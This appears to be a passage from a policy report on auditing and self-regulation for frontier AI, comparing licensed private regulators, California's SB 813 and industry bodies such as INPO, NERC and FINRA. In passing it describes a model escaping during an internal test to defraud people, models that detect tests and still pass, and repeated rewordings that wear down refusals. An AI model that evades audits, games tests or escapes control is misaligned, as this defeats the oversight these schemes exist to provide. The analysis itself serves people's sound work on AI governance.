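Re-audits are the most promising remedy for rare failures, because they can expose a careless auditor before anything goes wrong. They would be harder to carry out than in Gujarat, where the engineers used the auditors' own methods and could return within days. An AI developer may have changed its model before the re-audit, so it would have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested. Two competent teams might also reach different conclusions about the same model, so it would be fairer to judge the original auditor on whether it ran the tests and reported the results honestly than on whether it reached the right conclusion.

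Another way to check auditors comes from a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, which Duflo and her co-authors mention. The person in charge secretly changes what a monitor should observe, then checks whether the monitor reports it. A clearinghouse could have its own engineers plant a dangerous behaviour in a model and then give the model to auditors. If an auditor missed four out of five such faults, everyone would have good reason to distrust its certificates, even if no real model had ever caused a catastrophe. The method works only if auditors don't recognise the planted faults as exercises and the faults resemble the ones that matter.

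### Publishing every result

Publishing ratings is the direct remedy for ratings shopping. In 2008 the three main credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their work before delivering a rating. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, payment in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but the issuer can still withhold a rating it dislikes. They would therefore require disclosure of every rating an issuer requests. They also recommend oversight of the agencies' methods, because an agency paid in advance has less reason to work hard.

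Publishing a full AI audit could be dangerous, because a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard would also show attackers how to do it. The Council on Foreign Relations expects some findings to be matters of national security. A clearinghouse could instead announce each audit and name the auditor when the audit begins, then later publish the outcome and how much access the developer gave. It would send the details only to the government. A developer could then not secretly abandon an unfavourable audit, though it might still ask auditors informally what they were likely to find before hiring one.

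The public would need to know about auditors' access because developers currently grant it as they choose, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. An auditor that the clearinghouse picked by lottery would still see only what the developer decided to show it, unless the assignment included the right to inspect.

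## Competing private regulators licensed by government

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed what they call a regulatory market in 2019. Developers would choose their auditor, which they could not do under a clearinghouse, but only from private bodies that hold a government licence.

### How the market would work

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that government choose the results it wants and let private firms compete to find the methods. It argues that legislatures cannot turn a goal such as safety into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI, and that standards bodies can, but only by letting their engineers settle questions that belong to voters. For example, an international standards document on bias in AI offers statistical measures of bias, whereas judges and juries decide discrimination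 cases by weighing evidence against legal ideas that took decades to develop.

For self-driving cars, government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate. It would license several private regulators that could show their methods were likely to achieve it, and every car company would have to hire one. One regulator might write rules and send inspectors, while another might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving. Each could impose requirements on its clients and fine them. Government would compare accident rates among the regulators' clients and could suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients' cars crashed too often.

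Companies could switch regulators, so regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark say regulators would not compete by being lenient, because a lenient regulator would lose its licence. That is true only for results that government can measure. If government tracks crashes but has no good measure of how easily hackers can take over a car, a regulator can win clients by being lenient about hacking, much as New York's garages were lenient about exhaust fumes.

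A regulator could hold licences from several countries, so a company could satisfy several governments through one contract. Each government would also have fewer bodies to supervise, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. But this reduction mostly disappears for frontier AI, where a government would supervise three or four regulators instead of about five developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a type of AI. With five developers and three regulators, the average regulator would have fewer than two clients and would depend heavily on keeping each one.

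Hadfield and Clark cite the failures of the credit rating agencies before 2008 and of the Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for AI regulation, as warnings. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and supervised it poorly before the two 737 MAX crashes. Hadfield and Clark conclude that government must pay for proper oversight of private regulators, and they admit that their scheme cannot create the political will to do so.

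### Ball's bargain

Dean Ball credits Hadfield and Clark as a main inspiration, but he would make joining optional for developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer may seek certification from one of these bodies, which then audits it every year. In return, the developer gets a safe harbour from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

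The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also does not cover the developer's own use of a model, so people could still sue if a model escaped during an internal test and defrauded them.

Ball defends the safe harbour by comparing AI with telephones and electricity. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. He also imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the seller were liable for everything people later did with that intelligence, nobody would sell the water. This is a good argument against making developers liable for every misuse. But a model, unlike a phone company, writes the harmful answer itself, and its developer can train it to refuse.

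Protection from lawsuits attracts developers to certification only if they fear being sued. Suppose certification costs a developer $20 million a year. If the developer expects to pay $5 million a year in claims over misuse, it will stay out unless the certificate also brings in customers. If it expects to pay $50 million, it will join, but victims then lose claims worth $50 million a year. The public gains if the certifier prevents more harm than the threat of those lawsuits would have.

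Victims of the largest disasters would lose less from the safe harbour than victims of smaller ones, because developers could not pay their claims in full anyway. After an attack that did $1 trillion of damage, victims could collect at most five cents on the dollar from a developer with $50 billion. Victims of a $300 million fraud might have recovered everything. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the safe harbour to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. That would preserve claims for the disasters that developers are least able to pay for, but remove them for victims whom developers could have paid in full.

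### Ball's safeguards against lenient regulators

The commission would audit each private body and decide periodically whether to renew its licence. It could also revoke a licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. To keep the bodies independent, Ball suggests making their staff sell shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off their boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background.

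Ball's main safeguard is that if the commission revokes a private regulator's licence, all of that regulator's clients lose their safe harbour. He imagines companies A and B choosing the most lenient regulator. If B's model then causes a major harm, A may lose its safe harbour too, so A has a reason to avoid that regulator in the first place.

Suppose the lenient regulator saves A $10 million a year and the safe harbour is worth $100 million. A will avoid the regulator only if it thinks the yearly chance of revocation is above 10%. The commission may be reluctant to revoke, because that would also punish careful clients. If three of the five frontier developers chose the same lenient regulator, revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the threat is least believable when most developers have chosen leniency. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and would keep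 it for serious misconduct. He does not say whether victims of the incident that led to revocation could then sue.

### California gives up the legal defence

In February 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced a similar plan, SB 813. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. Under the March 2025 draft, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a product was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

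This defence was broader than Ball's because it covered ordinary accidents and even gross negligence. It also protected companies that merely used the product. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that puts a certified driving system in its cars, notices serious faults and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could not sue either the company or the developer. The analysis also warns that certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients, and notes that Fathom hoped to become a certifier.

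The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, argued that the defence was unnecessary because a developer could already tell a court that it had followed a certifier's good standards, and that injured people should not lose their claims because of poor ones. Three advocacy groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down an airliner. They said its developer would escape liability even if the attorney general had already started to remove the certifier's designation.

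McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. Courts would have assumed that the developer of a certified product had taken due care unless the plaintiff brought evidence that it had not. This would have protected developers much less, since a plaintiff suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The bill stalled in committee that May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

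The bill returned in January 2026 with a new state commission to designate the private bodies, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs). By June the bill also required the commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with California law and one for going well beyond it. The final version has neither the commission nor the presumption. It passed the Assembly 67 to 6, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

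### What the signed law allows

Under the signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an auditor that California's Government Operations Agency has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. It may charge developers market rates to assess their systems, but its fee may not depend on the result. It must be free of the developer's control and manage its conflicts of interest. Starting a year after its designation, it must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence.

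The law gives an IVO no power to stop a release or fine a developer. Nobody has to hire one, and an IVO's approval is not a state endorsement. The law also doesn't set safety outcomes that AI systems must achieve, although setting them is the first step in Hadfield and Clark's plan.

A small part of the legal protection remains. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can use the audit as evidence of care, but the court can still find the developer careless. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do.

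The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and application rules. The law sets no date for the first designation. Until the agency identifies standards, the audit clause has nothing to apply to. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own rules on independence, according to CIO Dive.

### Virginia, Connecticut and Congress

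A January 2026 draft in Virginia came much closer to a regulatory market. The Virginia Senate Committee on General Laws and Technology's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would have required an IVO applying for a state licence to list the risks it would verify, define an acceptable level for each, and propose measurements and targets. The state would have had to revoke the licence if a verified model caused material harm of the kind the IVO was meant to prevent, although the state could first let the IVO correct the problem. Private applicants would have proposed the acceptable levels of risk, subject to the state's approval, whereas Hadfield and Clark want government to set those levels.

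The Virginia General Assembly passed a law that provides only for a study of IVOs. A joint commission of legislators is to consider whether Virginia should have IVOs and, if so, whether to license them, and to report by 1 November 2026. Fathom (2026) nevertheless called Virginia the first state to advance the IVO model through legislation.

The next month, Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot programme that the state's Department of Consumer Protection is to run. In Fathom's announcement, Hadfield praised it as a working framework in which government sets safety outcomes, licensed experts verify them, and companies opt in for the benefits. Voluntary participation is a large change from her original model, which required companies to hire a regulator. It makes the programme easier to pass but lets developers with something to hide stay out.

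In Congress, the June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, review their findings and refer suspected violations to the attorney general. But the IVOs would check whether a developer obeyed the act and had adequate safety policies, not whether its models achieved a required outcome.

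| Scheme | Must developers take part? | What they gain | Grounds for removing a private body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Yes | Permission to operate | Its clients miss the government's outcomes |
| Ball's framework | No | No tort suits over misuse by others | Negligence or misconduct |
| SB 813, March 2025 | No | A defence against nearly all injury and property claims | Misleading or broken plans, lost independence, obsolete methods, or significant harm from a certified product |
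| SB 813 as signed | No | Evidence to show a court | Misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and similar failings |
| Virginia's draft | No | Verification | Much as in SB 813 of March 2025 |
| Federal draft | Yes, if large | Compliance with the act | Failure to comply with the act |

California's signed law no longer lists harm from an approved product as a reason to revoke the designation of the independent verification organization (IVO) that approved it. Unless the agency adds that reason itself, an IVO with good records and no conflicts of interest could keep its designation after a product it approved causes a disaster.

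### Judging a regulator before anything happens

A regulatory market works when government can tell a good regulator from a bad one. If a good car regulator's clients had 1,000 accidents a year and a bad one's had 2,000, the difference would be obvious within a month or two.

Now suppose that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 among a good regulator's clients and 1 in 100 among a bad one's. The chances of ten years without a catastrophe are

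good regulator: 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99.0%

bad regulator: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4%

A decade without a catastrophe is therefore almost as likely under the bad regulator as under the good one. It would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk under a regulator was below 1 in 1,000. A catastrophe would be much better evidence, but revoking the licence afterwards could only help to prevent another.

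In Hadfield and Clark's own example for frontier AI, government would set a date by which developers had to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. Without waiting for outcomes, a group of experts would license companies whose testing "warrants high confidence" that a model does not make it easier for terrorists and other non-state groups to produce certain biological toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, review the companies often at first, and perhaps add specific measurements later.

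This is a sensible way to start, but the experts would be judging methods instead of results. People who can tell whether a test for biological danger is good enough could probably help government run it. Hadfield and Clark would reply that government is bad at inventing such tests, and that a guaranteed market would attract engineers and investors to the work. That is an advantage if the experts can recognise a better test.

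### Incidents, near misses and test scores

Government could also judge regulators by events more common than catastrophes. Ball suggests that legislators might later set targets for the number of incidents in which clients' models injure people or damage property. Government could learn a good deal about ordinary safety from such data. But a regulator could lower its count by taking only low-risk clients, such as makers of bookkeeping software, or by accepting a client's claim that the user was to blame.

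Even an honest regulator would neglect rare dangers. Suppose it can spend $10 million either to prevent 50 small frauds or to halve a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. Preventing the frauds would lower its expected incident count by 50, while halving the chance of catastrophe would lower it by 0.0005. Counting a catastrophe as a million incidents would make the second option score higher, but it would add no incentive for a regulator that already expects to lose its licence after any catastrophe.

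Near misses give earlier warning, but somebody has to notice and report them. For example, a filter might stop a model only after it has given half the instructions for making a toxin. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have 50 near misses and report 40, while a careless regulator's clients have 200 and report 10. A government that punished high counts would punish the careful regulator. It could instead excuse near misses that clients report promptly and revoke licences for concealment. It would need access to developers' records to detect concealment, and some regulators might hide serious reports among hundreds of trivial ones.

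Test scores are available before any harm. China already uses them for public chatbots. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. The limit on refusing acceptable questions is useful, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything. But developers compile the question banks themselves, so they could choose easy questions or train the model on them. A 95% refusal rate is also weak protection against a persistent attacker. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of success, twenty attempts would succeed at least once with probability

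1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Secret government tests would be harder to game. For drones with facial recognition, Hadfield and Clark propose that officials try to break into software that a private regulator has approved. Government testers could do the same with a sample of AI models and compare the failures each regulator had missed. A model that can detect tests might still pass, and the testers would need skills that government is short of. Hadfield and Clark accept that government would still have to recruit technical experts, though perhaps fewer than if it regulated developers directly.

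### A mandate in disguise?

Industry groups opposed SB 813 even though taking part was optional. The California Chamber of Commerce complained in summer 2026 that the proposed commission's standards might become "de facto regulatory benchmarks" without the public consultation and court review that normally apply to regulations. It also doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, feared that each state would define good practice differently, and wanted California to rely on established standards bodies.

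The signed law addresses much of this. It has no commission, requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and mandates working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Under the law, failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. Still, the chamber's worry is reasonable. A plaintiff could ask a jury why a developer skipped an audit that its rivals had bought, and an insurer or government buyer could refuse to deal with companies that had not hired an IVO. People who want more safety see this informal pressure as the best part of the law.

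Libertarians have a different reason for caution. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned legislators in 2025 against setting expectations too early about what rules should exist and who certifies that companies are making an effort. A stronger objection is that licensing regulators only moves central licensing up one level. If one public body decides who may judge AI systems, it can favour a single method or reject every unconventional applicant. Developers that must hire a regulator would then face much the same control as under a direct licence.

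Ball tries to prevent this by denying his commission broad power to make rules and by letting developers stay out. Under a compulsory scheme, the protection would depend on the government licensing private regulators whose methods truly differ. Hadfield and Clark also foresee that legislators might dictate technical details to private regulators after a major accident. The scheme would then turn into ordinary regulation just when people were most worried about catastrophe.

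Fathom's main reply to critics is that private bodies can update their standards much faster than legislators can amend a statute. In the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom compares IVOs with the private board that writes American accounting standards and with LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings. These examples show that private experts can write standards that whole industries use. But investors can compare a company's accounts with its later results, and owners can read a building's energy bills. There is no similar regular record of how close an AI model came to helping a terrorist.

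TechNet also complained that the January version lacked clear incentives, and that applies even more to the signed law. The chamber and its allies described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" when they opposed the auditor registry. Hadfield and Clark would create an industry of private regulators by requiring developers to hire them, and Ball would do it by offering legal protection. California does neither, so its IVOs will have to find clients who want an assessment for other reasons.

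## Nuclear, electricity and brokerage self-regulation

An industry can also regulate itself through a single body that its firms fund and that writes and enforces their rules. Such a self-regulatory organization (SRO) has no competitors, so it does not have to be lenient to win clients, but it depends on the firms it regulates for money and often for staff. In the United States, each of the nuclear, electricity and brokerage industries has had its own SRO for decades.

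### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for stricter regulation and told the industry to police itself. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, Joseph Rees wrote in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that each utility had behaved like an "independent barony" before the accident. He found that executives afterwards understood that one more bad accident at any plant might close them all.

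Every company that the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. Dues from its 22 members provide most of its budget of about $110 million, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Its board consists of utility chief executives and INPO's own president. INPO has about 375 staff, some on loan from members for up to two years, and it matches the industry's salaries, which a government agency could not do.

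INPO writes its standards with the industry's help and sets them above the legal minimum. To check whether a plant meets them, it sends 18 to 25 specialists for a peer review. Many of the reviewers run other companies' reactors, so they know where to look for problems. They watch maintenance work and put the control room crew through a simulated emergency. A smaller team returns about two years later, and INPO's staff monitor each plant's data between visits.

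INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which leads to a shutdown. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the federal report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO's president at that time gathered the chief executives in a private room once a year and read out the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO announced only the plants with a 1. About 40% of plants had a 1, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

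The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Utilities insure their own plants against damage through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is separate from the liability pool for victims. The mutual sees INPO's ratings and charges less for plants with better ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show the mutual that it had equally good oversight, and no utility has ever tried. The NRC requires reactor owners to carry $1.06 billion of property insurance, so a utility that INPO suspended might lose its coverage and breach its public licence.

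INPO shows the results to almost nobody else, arguing that plant staff speak frankly only if their words stay private. If it finds that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the utility, and makes sure the NRC is informed if the utility doesn't report it. In 1991 federal auditors at the GAO found that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's evaluation reports. The secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether plants with poor grades have more dangerous failures.

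### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

INPO's reputation for toughness rests largely on its handling of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, arranged meetings and inspected again, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little. The NRC shut the plant down in March 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

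This demonstrates the NRC's power at least as strongly as INPO's, although people in the industry took it as proof of INPO's. Private pressure had failed for more than two years, and the executives lost their jobs while a public order was keeping their plant closed. Rees himself called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) uses the phrase to explain why INPO could do what other industry bodies could not.

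INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors both missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers repairing a cracked nozzle discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid. Only a stainless steel liner roughly a third of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water. In late 2001 the NRC's staff had drafted an order to close the plant early for an inspection, but then let the owner, FirstEnergy, run it until February. The company later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid.

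Davis-Besse bears more closely on rare catastrophes than Peach Bottom does. Sleeping operators are easy to recognise as a problem, but the corrosion at Davis-Besse was slow and out of sight, and cleaning and inspecting the reactor lid properly meant a longer shutdown. INPO promotes both safety and reliability, which usually go together because a plant that keeps breaking down is rarely safe. At Davis-Besse, however, keeping the plant running was the dangerous choice. In 2003 INPO began special review visits to look for this kind of leak.

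### How much of the safety record belongs to INPO

By most measures American reactors run far better than they did in 1979, and none has melted down since the Three Mile Island accident that year. Emergency shutdowns are much rarer, radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level by 2010, and the typical plant now produces more than 93% of the electricity it could generate.

INPO surely deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after 1979, and operators gained experience. Many states later deregulated electricity, so owners lost money whenever their plants stood idle. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%. According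 to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026), a 1998 MIT modelling study linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns, but a model of shutdowns is only indirect evidence about meltdown risk.

The lack of meltdowns is weaker evidence than it looks. Commercial reactors in the United States had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, and have run for roughly 4,500 since. If the true risk had stayed at one meltdown in 500 reactor-years, the country should have had nine more, and the chance of having none would be

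e⁻⁹ ≈ 0.01%

Either the risk fell or it was never that high. Suppose it was one in 5,000 per reactor-year all along. The chance of at least one meltdown in the first 500 reactor-years would then be about 10%, and the chance of none in the next 4,500 about 41%. The record could therefore reflect slightly bad luck early on, without any improvement in safety. The fall in smaller failures makes real progress much more plausible, but the accident record alone is not enough to establish it.

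INPO's position may be weakening. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's supplier programme. Others are undecided, and an adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Start-ups have some reason to be suspicious of INPO. Devanney, a critic of the present system, calls it a monopoly controlled by the big utilities, which are not keen on new competitors, and says that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability premium. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, replies in Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that the utility chiefs on his board expect INPO to be demanding. He also says that only one of its activities, accrediting training, is directly tied to NRC rules, so a newcomer can stay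 out of most of the others.

The NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture and calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He may be right about the reviews, but if utilities obey INPO partly because the NRC backs it, weakening the NRC would eventually weaken INPO too.

### Electricity rules that became law

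Electricity companies depend on each other more directly than nuclear operators do, because a failure on one company's lines can black out its neighbours within minutes. After a blackout across the Northeast in 1965, they formed the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose rules were voluntary for almost forty years.

On 14 August 2003, several Ohio power lines belonging to FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, sagged into trees. The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room had failed, so its operators did not realise what was happening, and the outage spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The Washington Times (2004) reported that investigators found at least seven violations of NERC's rules, and NERC had no power to punish any of them. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists causes that had appeared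 in earlier blackouts, among them untrimmed trees and badly trained operators, which the companies had known how to address since 1965.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable, and its first recommendation was for binding rules with substantial penalties. Congress adopted this approach in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Under the act, NERC still drafts the standards, and the industry votes on them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to address a problem, but NERC still writes the standard. The first standards became binding in June 2007. Electricity companies pay for NERC under a budget that FERC approves, and generally pass the cost on to customers.

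NERC and six regional bodies audit the companies. They cannot expel a utility without cutting off its customers' power, so they rely on fines, which the law originally limited to $1 million per violation per day. Florida Power & Light paid $25 million after a 2008 blackout, and in 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its security standards. FERC can review any penalty and investigate on its own.

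North America has not had another cascading blackout on the scale of 2003, but in February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas supplies in Texas, and grid operators cut power to millions of homes to prevent a total collapse. More than 200 people died. After a similar but smaller disaster in 2011, federal and NERC staff had recommended protecting plants against the cold, and NERC had issued guidance, but no binding national standard followed until after the 2021 storm.

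The new cold-weather rules appear to help. NERC's chief executive told Congress that grid operators did not have to cut anyone off when another large storm arrived in January 2026 (Robb 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*). Ice on local lines still left about a million people without power. Robb credits years of preparation but calls the event a near miss, adding that the storm was milder than forecast and that closed schools and offices reduced demand.

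Together, the cases of trees and frozen power plants are fairly persuasive evidence that binding rules work better than voluntary advice. In both, experts had identified the danger, companies had largely neglected voluntary advice, and performance improved after the rules became binding. This only compares performance before and after the change, so better equipment may explain part of the improvement. The power plant case also shows that an industry can be slow to vote for rules that bind it, even when a federal agency oversees it.

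### Brokers and their licence to trade

Brokers founded the National Association of Securities Dealers in 1939, after Congress invited them to regulate their own trade under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2007 the association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). A firm that sells shares to the public generally has to join FINRA, and its brokers must pass FINRA's exams and register. FINRA oversees about 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 brokers, and gets most of its income from member fees.

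FINRA writes detailed rules of conduct, which the SEC must approve, and examines each firm at least once every four years. Hearing panels decide disputed cases, and a firm or broker can appeal to the SEC. A federal court has questioned whether FINRA may expel a firm before the SEC reviews the decision.

FINRA often punishes firms and individuals. In 2016, a heavy year for penalties, it imposed fines of about $174 million, expelled 24 firms and barred 517 individuals. Its largest fine, $57 million against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was roughly 3% of the company's revenue that year. Expulsion is a much stronger threat than a fine, because an expelled firm cannot simply keep trading outside the organization, as defaulting brokers in Exchange Alley might have done.

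FINRA's record on the largest frauds is poor. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates from a bank in Antigua, partly through a brokerage that belonged to FINRA. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that at least five sources had given it credible warnings about the fraud between 2003 and 2005. Its staff hesitated partly because they were unsure that certificates from a foreign bank fell under their authority. Bernard Madoff, who had once chaired the Nasdaq stock market, ran an even larger fraud from an advisory business inside a member firm. FINRA had no authority over investment advisers, and its examiners did not follow up facts that should have prompted questions.

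The SEC did no better. Its examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997, and it had received repeated, detailed complaints about Madoff. Supporters of private regulation can fairly say that the SEC failed despite having more power. But the SEC and the self-regulator were supposed to catch each other's mistakes, and they both made the same mistake, as happened at Davis-Besse.

Ordinary misconduct is easier to study, because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) used these records to follow about 1.2 million advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a regulator's penalty. Those with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

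About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, so roughly 72 of every 100 offenders stayed in the business. The firms that hired them tended to have more offenders already. Egan and his co-authors also found more misconduct in counties with many elderly or less educated residents, who are probably less likely to look up a broker's history.

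These figures show that a good deal of repeated misconduct can persist despite compulsory membership, public records and a real power to expel. They do not measure how much worse brokers would behave without FINRA. FINRA could bar more repeat offenders, which would make its record easier to defend.

### Chemical companies without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members of its main trade association, about 180 companies, had to accept six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices.

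Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. The reports did not need outside verification. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled no company for breaking the codes.

King and Lenox compared members with other American chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, weighting emissions by toxicity. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Under the programme, members cut their emissions no faster than non-members. Members appeared slower in some tests, but the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies and plants. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, so a trade association looking only at its members could have called the programme a success.

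The results for accidents are better, though less certain. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Using one method, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Using another, they estimated 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point. The larger estimate is reliable only if regulatory pressure over pollution affected accidents solely by leading companies to join the programme. That is a strong assumption, since a manager worried about inspectors might replace a leaking valve whether or not the company had joined.

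It would make sense for members to take more care over accidents than over emissions. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, kills its workers and gets on television, while a steady leak mostly harms neighbours who may never learn of it.

From 2005 the association required members to get certificates from outside auditors. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents, which suggests that a lack of checks was not the programme's only weakness.

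### Which conditions matter

| | INPO | NERC since 2007 | FINRA | Responsible Care before 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What one firm's failure costs the others | Perhaps the future of every reactor | Blackouts within minutes | Usually little, and rivals may gain its customers | Public trust |
| Who learns of a failing | Utilities, their insurer and sometimes the NRC | NERC and FERC, with many penalties public | Anybody who looks up the record | The association, if the firm admits it |
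| Cost of exclusion | Insurance, and so perhaps the licence | None possible, so fines instead | The right to do business | Membership of a trade association |
| Public regulator behind the rules | NRC | FERC | SEC | None for the codes |

When a scandal at one firm hurts the whole industry, firms have a reason to monitor one another, but that reason weakens as the number of firms grows. Suppose a scandal would cost an industry $100 billion, spread equally among its firms, and monitoring a careless rival would cut the yearly chance of a scandal by 0.1 percentage points. That monitoring would be worth about $4.5 million a year to one of 22 nuclear operators but only about $30,000 to one of 3,300 brokers, so a broker would sensibly leave it to others.

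Shared fate is not enough to make firms follow their own rules, even when there are only a few firms. Electricity companies shared the risk of cascading failure from the beginning and still ignored their rules. NERC is the most useful of the four cases here because Congress changed the penalties while the companies, the wires and the shared risk stayed much the same. This suggests binding penalties were responsible for much of the improvement in compliance.

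Shared fate can also tempt firms to hide a problem instead of fixing it. King and Lenox observe that chemical companies joined forces to protect their reputation, which a trade association can do by changing what people think. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident hurt the others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the industry had its self-regulatory body. This protected the companies but also gave them less reason to keep the body strict.

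Secrecy carries the same risk. Plant staff probably tell INPO's reviewers things they would never tell a journalist, and a chief executive may accept harsh criticism more readily in private. This confidentiality works as long as someone with public authority learns of the serious cases. Peach Bottom's owner resisted private criticism for two years, and Responsible Care's members kept their failings private while no regulator backed its codes. FINRA's openness let outsiders measure how often brokers reoffend, but they can't do a similar analysis of INPO's grades because those are secret.

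The power to expel matters only if a firm needs what it would lose. Public law makes a utility's need for insurance and a broker's need for permission to trade pressing, whereas a chemical company expelled from its association could have gone on selling chemicals.

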